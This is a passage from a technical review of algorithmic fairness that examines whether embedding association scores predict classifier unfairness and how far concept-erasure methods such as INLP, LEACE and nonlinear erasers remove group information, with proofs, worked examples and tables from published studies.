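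| Task and attribute | Correlation, pleasant and unpleasant words | Correlation, toxic and non-toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, gender | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Toxic comments, race | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Toxic comments, religion | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Hate speech, religion | 0.23 | 0.43 |

All six correlations rose, which supports the objection. But with 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one does. The largest increase was for gender in a generation task, where the correlation with the toxicity of the models' text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. That figure comes from about a dozen models, because the researchers left out several that are unsuited to writing text. The extrinsic scores for generation are also unstable, and this noise weakens any correlation with them.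 Raising GPT-2's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes its word choice more random, increased the share of negative continuations from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Katô and Miyao pointed out that nobody had debiased any of those 19 models, so they returned to word2vec and fastText and used the original study's two methods to make 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias. This time they drew the word lists from the test data. For WinoBias, they used its occupations plus "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used words typical of hateful tweets and words typical of tweets that target each group or sound like it. The table gives rank correlations with WEAT. F1 combines precision and recall in one score. The standard lists are the career and family list for gender and the list of first names for race.

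| Gap | word2vec, matched lists | word2vec, standard lists | fastText, matched lists | fastText, standard lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, ambiguous sentences, F1 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| WinoBias, unambiguous sentences, F1 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.17 |
| Hate speech, gender, precision | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Hate speech, gender, recall | 0.33 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
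| Hate speech, race, precision | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.09 | −0.17 |
| Hate speech, race, recall | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.13 | 0.08 |

The objection was right for coreference, by a wide margin. But in the matched condition, Katô and Miyao used the WinoBias occupations both to modify the embeddings and to score them, while in the standard condition they used the WEAT words for both. So WEAT predicts the gap in coreference if the debiasing targeted the words the task depends on. A developer who debiases an embedding for general use doesn't know which words those will be.

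Matching the lists helped much less with hate speech. If an embedding associates African-American-sounding words with hateful ones, the detector should flag more of the tweets that contain them, which lowers its precision on those tweets and raises its recall. The reasoning for gender is similar. All eight correlations in the matched columns have the predicted sign, which hints at a real effect, but only one (0.33) is statistically significant. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Coreference in WinoBias requires linking a pronoun to one of two occupations, which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. Classifiers of biographies, applications and comments also weigh a whole text, so the hate speech result is probably the better guide for them.

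### Words about a group and texts from its members

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that there was no reason to expect association bias and fairness to correlate. Association bias concerns how a model encodes words for a group, while fairness, as they define it, is whether the model works as well for users in that group as for other users. The two are connected only if members of a group use the words for that group more often than other people do, or use them differently.

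They illustrate this with an invented population of northerners, easterners, southerners and westerners, in which each group uses another group's name as a negative word. Southerners say "northern" in a quarter of their messages, so a sentiment classifier learns that the word is negative. Removing that association does nothing for northerners, who never use the word, and removes evidence the classifier uses to judge southerners' messages. In a real example from Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user is a young woman, so debiasing those names would affect those users, not the singers.

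Cabello and colleagues also compared three association scores with a performance gap in 13 language models. The gap was the difference in how well a model's guesses for a missing word matched men's and women's guesses. They report only the sign of each correlation, but their published scores are enough to calculate one. The correlation between the size of LPBS, the fill-in-the-blank score, and the size of the gap in precision is about −0.04. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.58 to 0.52, so this result can't rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

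The thought experiment is sound, but it applies poorly to the classifiers where debiasing matters most, such as those used in hiring or admissions. A woman's biography contains "she", and often other gendered words that scrubbing misses. Words about a group are concentrated in texts about its members, and the thought experiment applies only when there is no such connection. Association and unfairness could therefore be related in these classifiers, but whether association predicts unfairness has to be measured.

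### Strong correlations within a single model

Several studies do report strong correlations, but they use a different design that compares one model's associations item by item, across nationalities or occupations.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied models fine-tuned to summarize text. They took biographies that state the subject's nationality and replaced the name with one from another country. One summarizer, BART, wrongly gave the nationality suggested by the new name in 27.1% of cases for Asian names and 2.8% for American ones. To measure the intrinsic association between names and nationalities, they had the pretrained model complete "[Name] is a citizen of" and recorded how often it chose the country the name came from. Across 15 nationalities, the rank correlation between this score and the error rate was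 about 0.8. Fine-tuning BART on cleaner news data made the errors much rarer, but the correlation remained strong, at above 0.9.

For prompted models, whose weights do not change, the correlations are higher still. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) tested two sizes of Llama 3 along with Falcon and Mistral. It measured how much more often each model linked each of 40 occupations to a male pronoun than to a female one, once using the probabilities the model gave to continuations of WinoBias sentences and once using its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same sentences. The two measures had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, and at least 0.92 when the prompt called for gender equality or for misogyny. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a fuller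 study by the same group, found similar correlations for age and socioeconomic status in a question-answering task, and weaker ones for nationality (0.42 or more) and sexual orientation (0.47 or more).

These results show that prompting doesn't remove a model's stereotypes. They are weaker evidence about premise 2, since the intrinsic score and the task score come from the same sentences, metric and weights. A correlation also ignores the size of the bias, which fairness criteria such as the TPR gap depend on. Prompting cut the larger Llama model's average bias from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points, but the correlation was still 0.94 because the pattern across occupations stayed similar. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) adds that the studies with strong correlations mostly concern generated text rather than the kind of structured decisions a classifier makes.

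Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested such decisions on eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. The group signal was a Chilean surname, either typical of the elite or common. The study measured association by asking each model to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of school for a person with that surname. It measured decisions by having each model score 192 invented candidates for academic places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, changing only the surname. Gemini assigned 62 more points to high-status categories for elite surnames than for common ones, yet its average candidate scores for the two groups differed by only 0.01 points. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Llama 4 Maverick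 had the largest standardized effect, just under that limit, but one of the weakest associations. However, every candidate's file contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the surname might have more influence when a file contains less.

Even two measures taken from what a model writes can disagree. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), on stereotypes in Nepal, finds that a model's agreement with a stereotype is weakly and often negatively related to how often it completes sentences in line with that stereotype. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) finds that, in five open models, the correlation between bias in the written reasoning and bias in the answer that followed is mostly below 0.6.

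### What a correlation can and cannot show

A high correlation between association scores and unfair classification may come from a shared cause. The share of women in an occupation has a correlation of 0.90 with Caliskan and colleagues' association scores, and of 0.85 with the bag-of-words classifier's TPR gap in Bias in Bios. If both figures held for one set of occupations, the correlation between the association scores and the TPR gap would have to be at least 0.90 × 0.85 − √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)), or about 0.54. Both figures reflect the gender makeup of occupations. The bag-of-words classifier uses no embedding, so debiasing the embedding would not change its decisions.

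Item-by-item studies of fine-tuned models are the most vulnerable to this problem, because the task data can contain the same stereotypes as the pretraining corpus. Steed and colleagues found that biases in the fine-tuning data explained disparities after fine-tuning better than the pretrained model did. Comparing models fine-tuned on the same task data reduces the risk, and deliberately altering the embedding, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did, reduces it further.

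A low correlation can also mislead if the models differ too little. If the true correlation across all possible models is 0.6, but a researcher happens to collect models whose scores are spread only half as widely, the expected correlation in that sample is about 0.35. With 19 models, it would usually not reach significance. The surname study is an extreme case. Across its eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.59 to 0.79. The surname affected decisions in hardly any of the models, so there was almost no variation in its effect to correlate with association. The finding that most of the effects were close to zero is much better evidence than the correlation.

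Katô and Miyao solved the problem of range by making some embeddings worse on purpose, but their correlations of around 0.9 cover a range that includes heavily stereotyped embeddings nobody would deploy. A developer who has already debiased an embedding is at the low end of that range and wants to know whether a WEAT score of zero means that the performance gap has closed. In Katô and Miyao's coreference experiments, the system's F1 at a score of zero was still about 0.1 higher on sentences that fit the stereotype than on sentences that contradicted it.

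## Whether a classifier can recover erased information

Premise 3 is that a classifier cannot recover what debiasing removed. Projecting word vectors away from a gender direction does not prevent such recovery. Concept erasure is a more ambitious method that transforms a representation so that a specified class of models can no longer predict a chosen attribute from it.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, is the forerunner of the current methods. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction that classifier used by projecting all representations onto its null space, and repeats with a new classifier until none succeeds. Each round also deletes any other information along that direction. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues used INLP to erase part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from BERT. After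 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted 17 dimensions and required no classifier.

### Linear guardedness and equal group means

Let X be the representation and Z the protected attribute, coded 0 or 1 by group. (In the earlier calculation about demographic parity, Z was the debiased representation.) X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor b + w·X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Squared error and the logistic loss that most linear classifiers minimize are both convex, but the error rate is not, so the definition does not cover accuracy.

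Belrose and colleagues proved that X linearly guards Z exactly when both groups have the same mean representation, E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 0].

Suppose first that the means are equal. By Jensen's inequality, when the loss is convex, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. That average score is b + w·(group mean), which is the same for both groups. Giving everyone that score would therefore do at least as well, so using X does not lower the average loss.

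If the means differ, we can lower the logistic loss of the best constant guess by adding a small weight on the direction in which they differ. The constant guess is therefore not the best linear predictor, so X does not guard Z.

Equal means also amount to zero covariance between Z and every coordinate of X. A developer can compute covariances directly, which is why LEACE does not need to train anything. Its formula is

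r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ).

- μ is the mean of all representations, so x − μ is the deviation of this one from the average.
- Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. Multiplying by Σ^−½ "whitens" the data, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and the coordinates are uncorrelated.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariance between X and Z. With two groups this is a single direction, the one in which the whitened group means differ.
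- Σ^½ reverses the whitening, so that the part to be subtracted is back on the original scale.

With two groups, the formula simplifies to r(x) = x − t(x)δ, where δ is the mean of group 1 minus the mean of group 0, and t(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The average of t is 1 higher in group 1 than in group 0, so subtracting t(x)δ makes the two means equal. Belrose and colleagues also proved that no linear map, with or without an added constant, equalizes the means with a smaller mean squared change to the representations. The means are exactly equal on the data used to compute μ, Σ and δ, but only approximately equal on new data.

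### Equal means with visible groups

A small invented example shows how much information about group membership can remain when the group means are equal. Let W be the task label, with 1 for "qualified", and let P(W = 1) be 0.8 in group Z = 1 and 0.2 in group Z = 0. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, W and Z. The group means are (0.8, 1) and (0.2, 0), which differ by (0.6, 1). Erasure removes that direction, leaving only the coordinate W − 0.6Z.

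| Group | Label | Share of the group | W − 0.6Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | Qualified | 80% | 0.4 |
| Z = 1 | Unqualified | 20% | −0.6 |
| Z = 0 | Qualified | 20% | 1 |
| Z = 0 | Unqualified | 80% | 0 |

Both groups have a mean of 0.2 (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 in group 1 and 0.2 × 1 in group 0), so the coordinate linearly guards Z. Within each label, however, the coordinate determines Z, because a qualified person scores 0.4 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, and an unqualified person scores −0.6 in group 1 and 0 in group 0.

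A classifier that accepts everyone above 0.5 rejects every qualified member of group 1 and accepts every qualified member of group 0, a TPR gap of 100 points. A classifier that accepts everyone above 0.2 accepts all the qualified members of both groups and no one else. Both are linear classifiers on the same erased representation. If the groups are equal in size, a least-squares regression of W on the coordinate puts the cut-off at exactly 0.2, so a developer who fits a new classifier after erasure would find the good threshold here. Real data are noisier, and with that noise erasure does harm at any threshold. It reduces the distance between qualified members of group 1 and unqualified members of group 0 on the label coordinate from 1 to 0.4, so noise can easily mix them up.

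Neither threshold gives demographic parity. The first accepts 0% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and the second accepts 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Belrose and colleagues list "statistical parity" of every linear classifier among the conditions equivalent to guardedness, but this holds for the average score, not for the decisions made by applying a threshold to the scores.

Results on Bias in Bios also depend on the classifier. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of the biographies and measured the TPR gap as a root mean square over occupations, which gives large gaps extra weight. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the improvement, even though no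 linear classifier trained on those representations could predict gender. In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) also tested LEACE with BERT and found an even smaller benefit, with the gap falling from 16.2 to 14.5 points.

### Binary and multiclass classifiers

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked when a classifier's decisions can reveal an attribute that linear models cannot predict from the representation. They studied log-linear models, which include logistic regression for two classes and softmax classifiers for more than two.

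A theorem for the two-class case covers simplified logistic models, which output only two probabilities, one for each side of a dividing line. If no such model gets more than a small amount ε of information about Z from the representation, then none gets more than ε from a linear classifier's yes-or-no decisions. A model that guesses the group from those decisions can only keep the classifier's dividing line, swap its sides or ignore it. In each case, the result is another simplified logistic model applied to the representation, so the assumption already limits it to ε.

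They proved a similar result for accuracy. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier predicts the group with accuracy more than ε above chance. Then the rates at which any binary linear classifier accepts the two groups differ by at most 2ε.

LEACE does not guarantee the assumption of either theorem. In the worked example, with groups of equal size, the rule "guess group 1 if the coordinate is above 0.2" is right 80% of the time, although logistic regression would learn nothing. That accuracy is 0.3 above chance, and the acceptance rates at that threshold, 80% and 20%, differ by 0.6, the most the theorem allows. A developer who wants to rely on the theorem has to check the accuracy of linear classifiers directly, because a linear classifier can be accurate even when its loss is no better than that of a constant guess.

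With more than two classes the protection fails even in principle. Ravfogel and colleagues give a construction with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. To make it concrete, put women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both group means are (0, 0), so the representation linearly guards gender. Now take a softmax classifier with four classes, whose weight vectors point into the four quadrants:

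- class 1: α(1, 1)
- class 2: α(−1, 1)
- class 3: α(−1, −1)
- class 4: α(1, −1)

A woman at (1, 1) gets scores of 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the softmax function gives class 1 a probability of 99.5%. Each of the other points is assigned to its own class in the same way. Anyone who sees the predicted class then knows the gender, because classes 1 and 3 contain only women and classes 2 and 4 only men. The boundary between any two classes is a straight line, but choosing the largest of four scores combines several lines into a nonlinear rule. The general theorem covers any data that linear boundaries can divide into regions with one gender each, if the classifier has a class for every region.

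Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT representations of Bias in Bios, after removing gender with a projection trained against a linear predictor. Classifiers that distinguished two occupations revealed little about gender, but softmax classifiers with only four to eight classes could recover it almost completely. The researchers trained the softmax classifiers to reveal gender, using classes that did not correspond to occupations. The experiment therefore shows that recovery is possible but does not measure how much an ordinary occupation classifier recovers. The refitted classifier of Belrose and colleagues, which had a gap of 0.158, is better evidence of how much an ordinary classifier recovers.

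### Imputation and conditional leakage

Part of what an embedding reveals about gender can be inferred from occupation alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) separates two ways of inferring an attribute Z. Imputation uses only the association between Z and the task label W. Conditional leakage is what the embedding reveals about Z among people with the same W. The paper is about privacy when a hospital shares embeddings for one authorized task, but conditional leakage also determines whether a classifier can treat equally qualified members of two groups differently.

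The paper measures inference by AUROC, the probability that a random case with the attribute gets a higher score than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Let β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0). Someone who knows only W can reach an AUROC of 0.5 + |β|/2, which the paper calls the imputation ceiling. In the worked example, β is 0.6, so the ceiling is 0.8.

The main theorem is that global guardedness, across the whole population, conflicts with guardedness within each task label whenever β is not zero. Suppose the mean of a linear score depends only on the task label, and is a for W = 0 and a + d for W = 1. The mean score is then a + P(W = 1 | Z = 1)d for group 1 and a + P(W = 1 | Z = 0)d for group 0, so the difference is βd. Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so if β is not zero, d must be, and the score is useless for the task. A linear score that is useful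 after global erasure must therefore have different group means within at least one label. In the worked example, d is 1 in both groups, and the −0.6Z term cancels a βd of 0.6.

The conflict remains even when erasure achieves full statistical independence. He and colleagues prove that if W and Z are associated, a representation that is independent of Z and still informative about W must contain information about Z among examples with the same label.

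They measured the effect on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. One attribute served as the task and another as the sensitive attribute. Of 100 pairs chosen in advance, 85 had enough images in every combination, with |β| between 0 and 0.684. The strongest association was between smiling and high cheekbones. The researchers applied LEACE to embeddings from four image models and then trained classifiers to recover the sensitive attribute:

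- A linear probe tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires.
- A linear classifier tested on new people scored between 0.538 and 0.554.
- Classifiers that also knew the task label, the better of a linear one and a small neural network in each test, scored between 0.860 and 0.900 within labels.

LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, but most of what remained is nonlinear, and the theorem about linear scores does not explain it. With the image model CLIP, a linear classifier given the label scored only 0.579 on average, and 0.619 for the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations. The two kinds of guardedness conflict only modestly when the association is weak.

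It was much larger in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so β was about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling was 0.886. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

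| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Inferring the tube from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Inferring the tube within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, a classifier could still infer the tube from the embedding within each diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, so the embedding contained information about the tube that the diagnosis did not. An auditor might miss this by comparing the embedding alone with the diagnosis, because the embedding was less predictive of the tube (0.804 against 0.886).

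Erasure also reversed a disparity. Before it, the linear classifier distinguished treated pneumothorax from images with neither pneumothorax nor a chest tube better (0.949) than it distinguished untreated pneumothorax from them (0.886). After LEACE, it did worse on treated cases (0.614) than on untreated ones (0.808). Erasure had moved the representations of treated patients towards those of healthy ones, as it did for the qualified members of group 1 in the worked example. The same arithmetic applies to gender and occupation.

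Task-conditional LEACE, shown in the third column of the table, is a variant that He and colleagues designed to avoid the conflict. It computes the covariance between X and Z separately for cases with W = 0 and cases with W = 1, then removes both resulting directions with the LEACE formula. Fitting it requires both labels for every case, but the same map then applies to everybody, without knowing their labels. On the fitting data, each linear score then has the same mean in both groups within each value of W. The association between score and group that comes from W itself remains.

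The variant cut the linear classifier's loss on the X-rays from 0.176 to 0.042 but left nonlinear inference within diagnoses practically unchanged (0.767 versus 0.771). On CelebA, its advantage over LEACE for the linear classifier appeared mainly among the strongly associated pairs and was not significant over all 85 pairs after correction for multiple tests. The choice between the two erasers also depends on the fairness criterion. Equal means within labels are a weak, linear form of what equalized odds requires, and equal means over the whole population are the corresponding form of demographic parity.

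### Why a failed probe does not prove removal

Developers usually check erasure by training a probe to recover the erased information and seeing it fail. This failure can be very weak evidence, as on the CelebA fitting data, where the probe scores exactly 0.5 because LEACE guarantees that score on the data used to fit it. Failure on new data is better evidence, but only about models of the same type as the probe.

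Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found a problem with methods that use a probe to decide what to remove. They proved that a probe for gender can rely on features of the task that merely correlate with gender, even if the gender features alone predict gender perfectly. The probes in their proof maximize the margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest points. If task features help separate the points nearest the line, giving those features some weight widens the margin, so the probe uses them although they add no accuracy.

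INLP then projects along the wrong direction. Suppose a representation has one number for profession and one for gender, and the probe uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) when it should use (0, 1). Projecting out the probe's direction moves two people with the same profession value and opposite genders from (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) to (−0.16, 0.12) and (0.8, −0.6). A classifier that looks only at the profession number and accepts everyone above zero would accept both people before the projection but only the second afterward. The projection makes a fair classifier unfair, and later rounds of INLP cannot restore the original profession value.

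Adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that a probe fails, has a related flaw. Kumar and colleagues describe two directions that limit the gender probe to 50% accuracy while allowing perfect prediction of profession. One uses only the profession feature, and the other mixes in gender. Training leads to the mixed one because its margin is larger. In experiments on four datasets, three of text and one synthetic, adversarial training often left about as much of the unwanted concept as ordinary training did. INLP removed more task information as the correlation between task and concept grew, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

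LEACE avoids the slanted probe because it computes its direction from the group means. It still removes task information that correlates with the attribute, as the X-rays show, because the group means differ partly due to the groups' different labels.

### The limits of perfect erasure

Early attempts to erase the nonlinear traces that linear erasure can leave mapped the representation into a larger space of nonlinear features and applied linear erasure there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops linear classifiers in that particular space, but a classifier that combines the same features nonlinearly can still find the attribute. On Bias in Bios, Mogharabin and colleagues found that one such method left the TPR gap at 16.5 points, slightly above the original 16.2. Their own method, which removes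 differences between group averages in a nonlinear feature space, reduced it to 15.2.

In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how much information can survive complete erasure. They call erasure perfect when the erased representation X′ has zero mutual information with Z, so that no model can predict Z from X′ better than by guessing. The information X′ keeps about the original representation X is then at most H(X | Z), the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Because X′ contains no information about Z, whatever it retains about X must concern differences within groups, and H(X | Z) is the total information in those differences.

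The bound counts how many bits erasure can preserve, regardless of whether they are useful. Suppose there are 1,024 equally common representations, half of them women's and half men's. Identifying one takes 10 bits, or 9 if the gender is known, so perfect erasure could lose only one bit. One way to achieve this is to pair each woman's representation with a man's and give both the same code. But if a code pairs a female nurse with a male surgeon, it keeps all 9 bits and makes the occupation impossible to read. The pairing also works neatly only because all the representations are equally common. The bound may be unattainable for other distributions, and the theory assumes that there are finitely many representations and that none occurs in both groups.

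Finding a good erasure function is a separate problem. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute without destroying the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

### Nonlinear erasure on Bias in Bios

Practical methods aim for less than perfect erasure, and Bias in Bios is one of their standard tests. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduced LEOPARD in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. It learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of representations match between groups, whereas LEACE matches only the means. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. They compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a neural network to transform the representation. The LEOPARD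 rows below come from a version that applies LEACE first. Neural networks predicted both gender and occupation from the BERT representations.

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.57 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 | 0.33 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 | 0.28 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.29 |
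| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | – | – |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | – | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.40 |

Guessing is correct 53.5% of the time for gender and 33.5% for occupation. The TPR gap is again a root mean square. The demographic parity gap is the sum, over all 28 occupations, of the absolute difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier assigns to each occupation.

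With 50 dimensions, gender accuracy was within a percentage point of guessing, but the TPR gap was still more than half its original size and the demographic parity gap was 0.29. If the representation contained no gender information, the demographic parity gap would be close to zero in a test set of about 100,000 biographies, so some gender information must have survived. Accuracy can miss this because a classifier can learn that a person is somewhat more likely to be a woman without changing its best guess.

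Part of the improvement in the TPR gap also comes from the occupation classifier becoming less accurate. A classifier that assigned everyone to the same occupation would have no gap. KRaM has the smallest gap in the table and the lowest occupation accuracy, 28 points below the original.

Methods published since then keep much more of the occupation signal. Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of encoders to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence on gender while retaining information about the task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses the same measure in a simpler design. An encoder produces the erased representation, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from that representation and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can drop it and keep everything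 else. The table gives approximate occupation accuracy for the two methods at about the same gender accuracy.

| Source of the representation | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

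On BERT, the 2026 method keeps 74% occupation accuracy at a level of gender accuracy where KRaM kept 51%, so strong nonlinear erasure no longer has to greatly reduce the classifier's accuracy. But Simai and colleagues warn that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee", and they compare accuracy on this dataset, not TPR gaps. Their proof that the method can remove gender and keep everything else assumes that everything else is independent of gender, which is not true of occupation in Bias in Bios. Their simulations suggest that small departures from this assumption do little harm, but the departure is large for some occupations in the data, such as surgeons, 85% of whom are men.

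This association also makes global and conditional erasure conflict again. Occupation alone is enough to predict gender correctly about 63% of the time, so if a classifier can recover occupation well from a representation but gender only 56% of the time, part of the link between them has been removed. The proof by He and colleagues shows that, in tasks with two labels, removing part of this link forces the representation to differ between men and women with the same label. With 28 occupations there is more room to avoid this, but *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fitted separate linear probes within each task class and found that most erasure methods kept high conditional leakage on Bias in Bios, even when they met the linear constraint over the whole population.

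## What a representation without group information can guarantee

Premise 4 is that a classifier without group information meets the fairness criterion. No practical erasure method removes all group information from a useful embedding, but suppose one did. Zemel and colleagues claimed that any classifier applied to such a "sanitized" representation would be fair. This is true for demographic parity as long as the population stays the same, but it is not true for equalized odds.

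### Independence gives demographic parity

Complete removal means that the representation is independent of the group, so every value of it is equally common in both groups. Every classifier applied to the representation then accepts both groups at the same rate, by the calculation that introduced premise 4. This holds for any type of classifier and any task, even if the user is trying to discriminate. Linear erasure makes the group means equal, which is not enough for independence.

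Removing only part of the group information also limits the gap in acceptance rates. Suppose a classifier accepts 55% of group a and 40% of group b. We can use it to guess the group by guessing a for the people it accepts and b for the people it rejects. These guesses are right for 55% of group a and 60% of group b, so their balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 57.5%. In general, this accuracy is 50% plus half the gap in acceptance rates. If no rule can guess the group from the representation with a balanced accuracy above 57.5%, then no classifier that uses only the representation can have a gap above 15 points.

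Madras and colleagues, among others, proved this bound. It resembles the theorem of Ravfogel and colleagues on linear classifiers but covers every classifier. It is hard to apply because it requires the accuracy of the best possible rule, and a probe gives the accuracy of only one rule.

### The cost in accuracy

Suppose 60% of group a and 30% of group b are qualified. A perfect classifier accepts those shares, so it violates parity by 30 percentage points. A classifier that satisfies parity accepts the same share of both groups, so it must make errors.

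In each group, the acceptance rate minus the base rate equals the share of people wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least as large as their difference:

- error rate in group a ≥ |p − 0.6|
- error rate in group b ≥ |p − 0.3|

The two distances add up to at least 0.3, whatever the value of p. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that in general, under demographic parity, the groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in base rates. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half that difference, which is 15% here. If the classifier has a parity gap of 0.1, the minimum sum falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

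These are the best possible results for three values of p:

| Share accepted in both groups | Errors in group a | Errors in group b |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 30%, all unqualified people accepted |
| 45% | 15%, all qualified people rejected | 15%, all unqualified people accepted |
| 30% | 30%, all qualified people rejected | None |

The overall error rate can hide these errors. If group b is a tenth of the population, accepting 60% of everyone gives an overall error rate of only 3%, even though the error rate in group b is 30%. A developer who minimizes overall error under parity would choose this acceptance rate. Whether the errors hurt group b depends on the decision. People wrongly accepted for a job may welcome it, but a loan hurts a borrower who can't repay it.

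Zhao and Gordon also measured the trade-off on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census in which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000. They trained a neural network to predict income with adversarial removal, in which a second network, the adversary, predicted gender from the first network's last hidden layer. They varied the weight given to the adversary.

| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference between them | Parity gap |
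|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

Under exact parity, the theorem requires a sum of at least 0.197, which the ordinary network already exceeded. The theorem therefore does not imply that an imperfect classifier like this one must lose accuracy to reach parity. In practice, cutting the gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points added only 0.9 points to the overall error. Increasing the adversary's weight another tenfold added 3.5 more points and barely reduced the gap. These errors are measured against the recorded labels, so if the labels underrate one group, part of the apparent loss of accuracy is not real.

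*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses an alternative, accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in both groups. A perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates. Zhao and Gordon prove that removing group information leads to accuracy parity if the labels contain no noise and the same rule predicts them best in both groups. But under those conditions, groups with the same mix of representations must also have equal base rates. The exact result therefore doesn't help when base rates differ, and on the Adult dataset the difference in error rates hardly changed.

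### Why equalized odds does not follow

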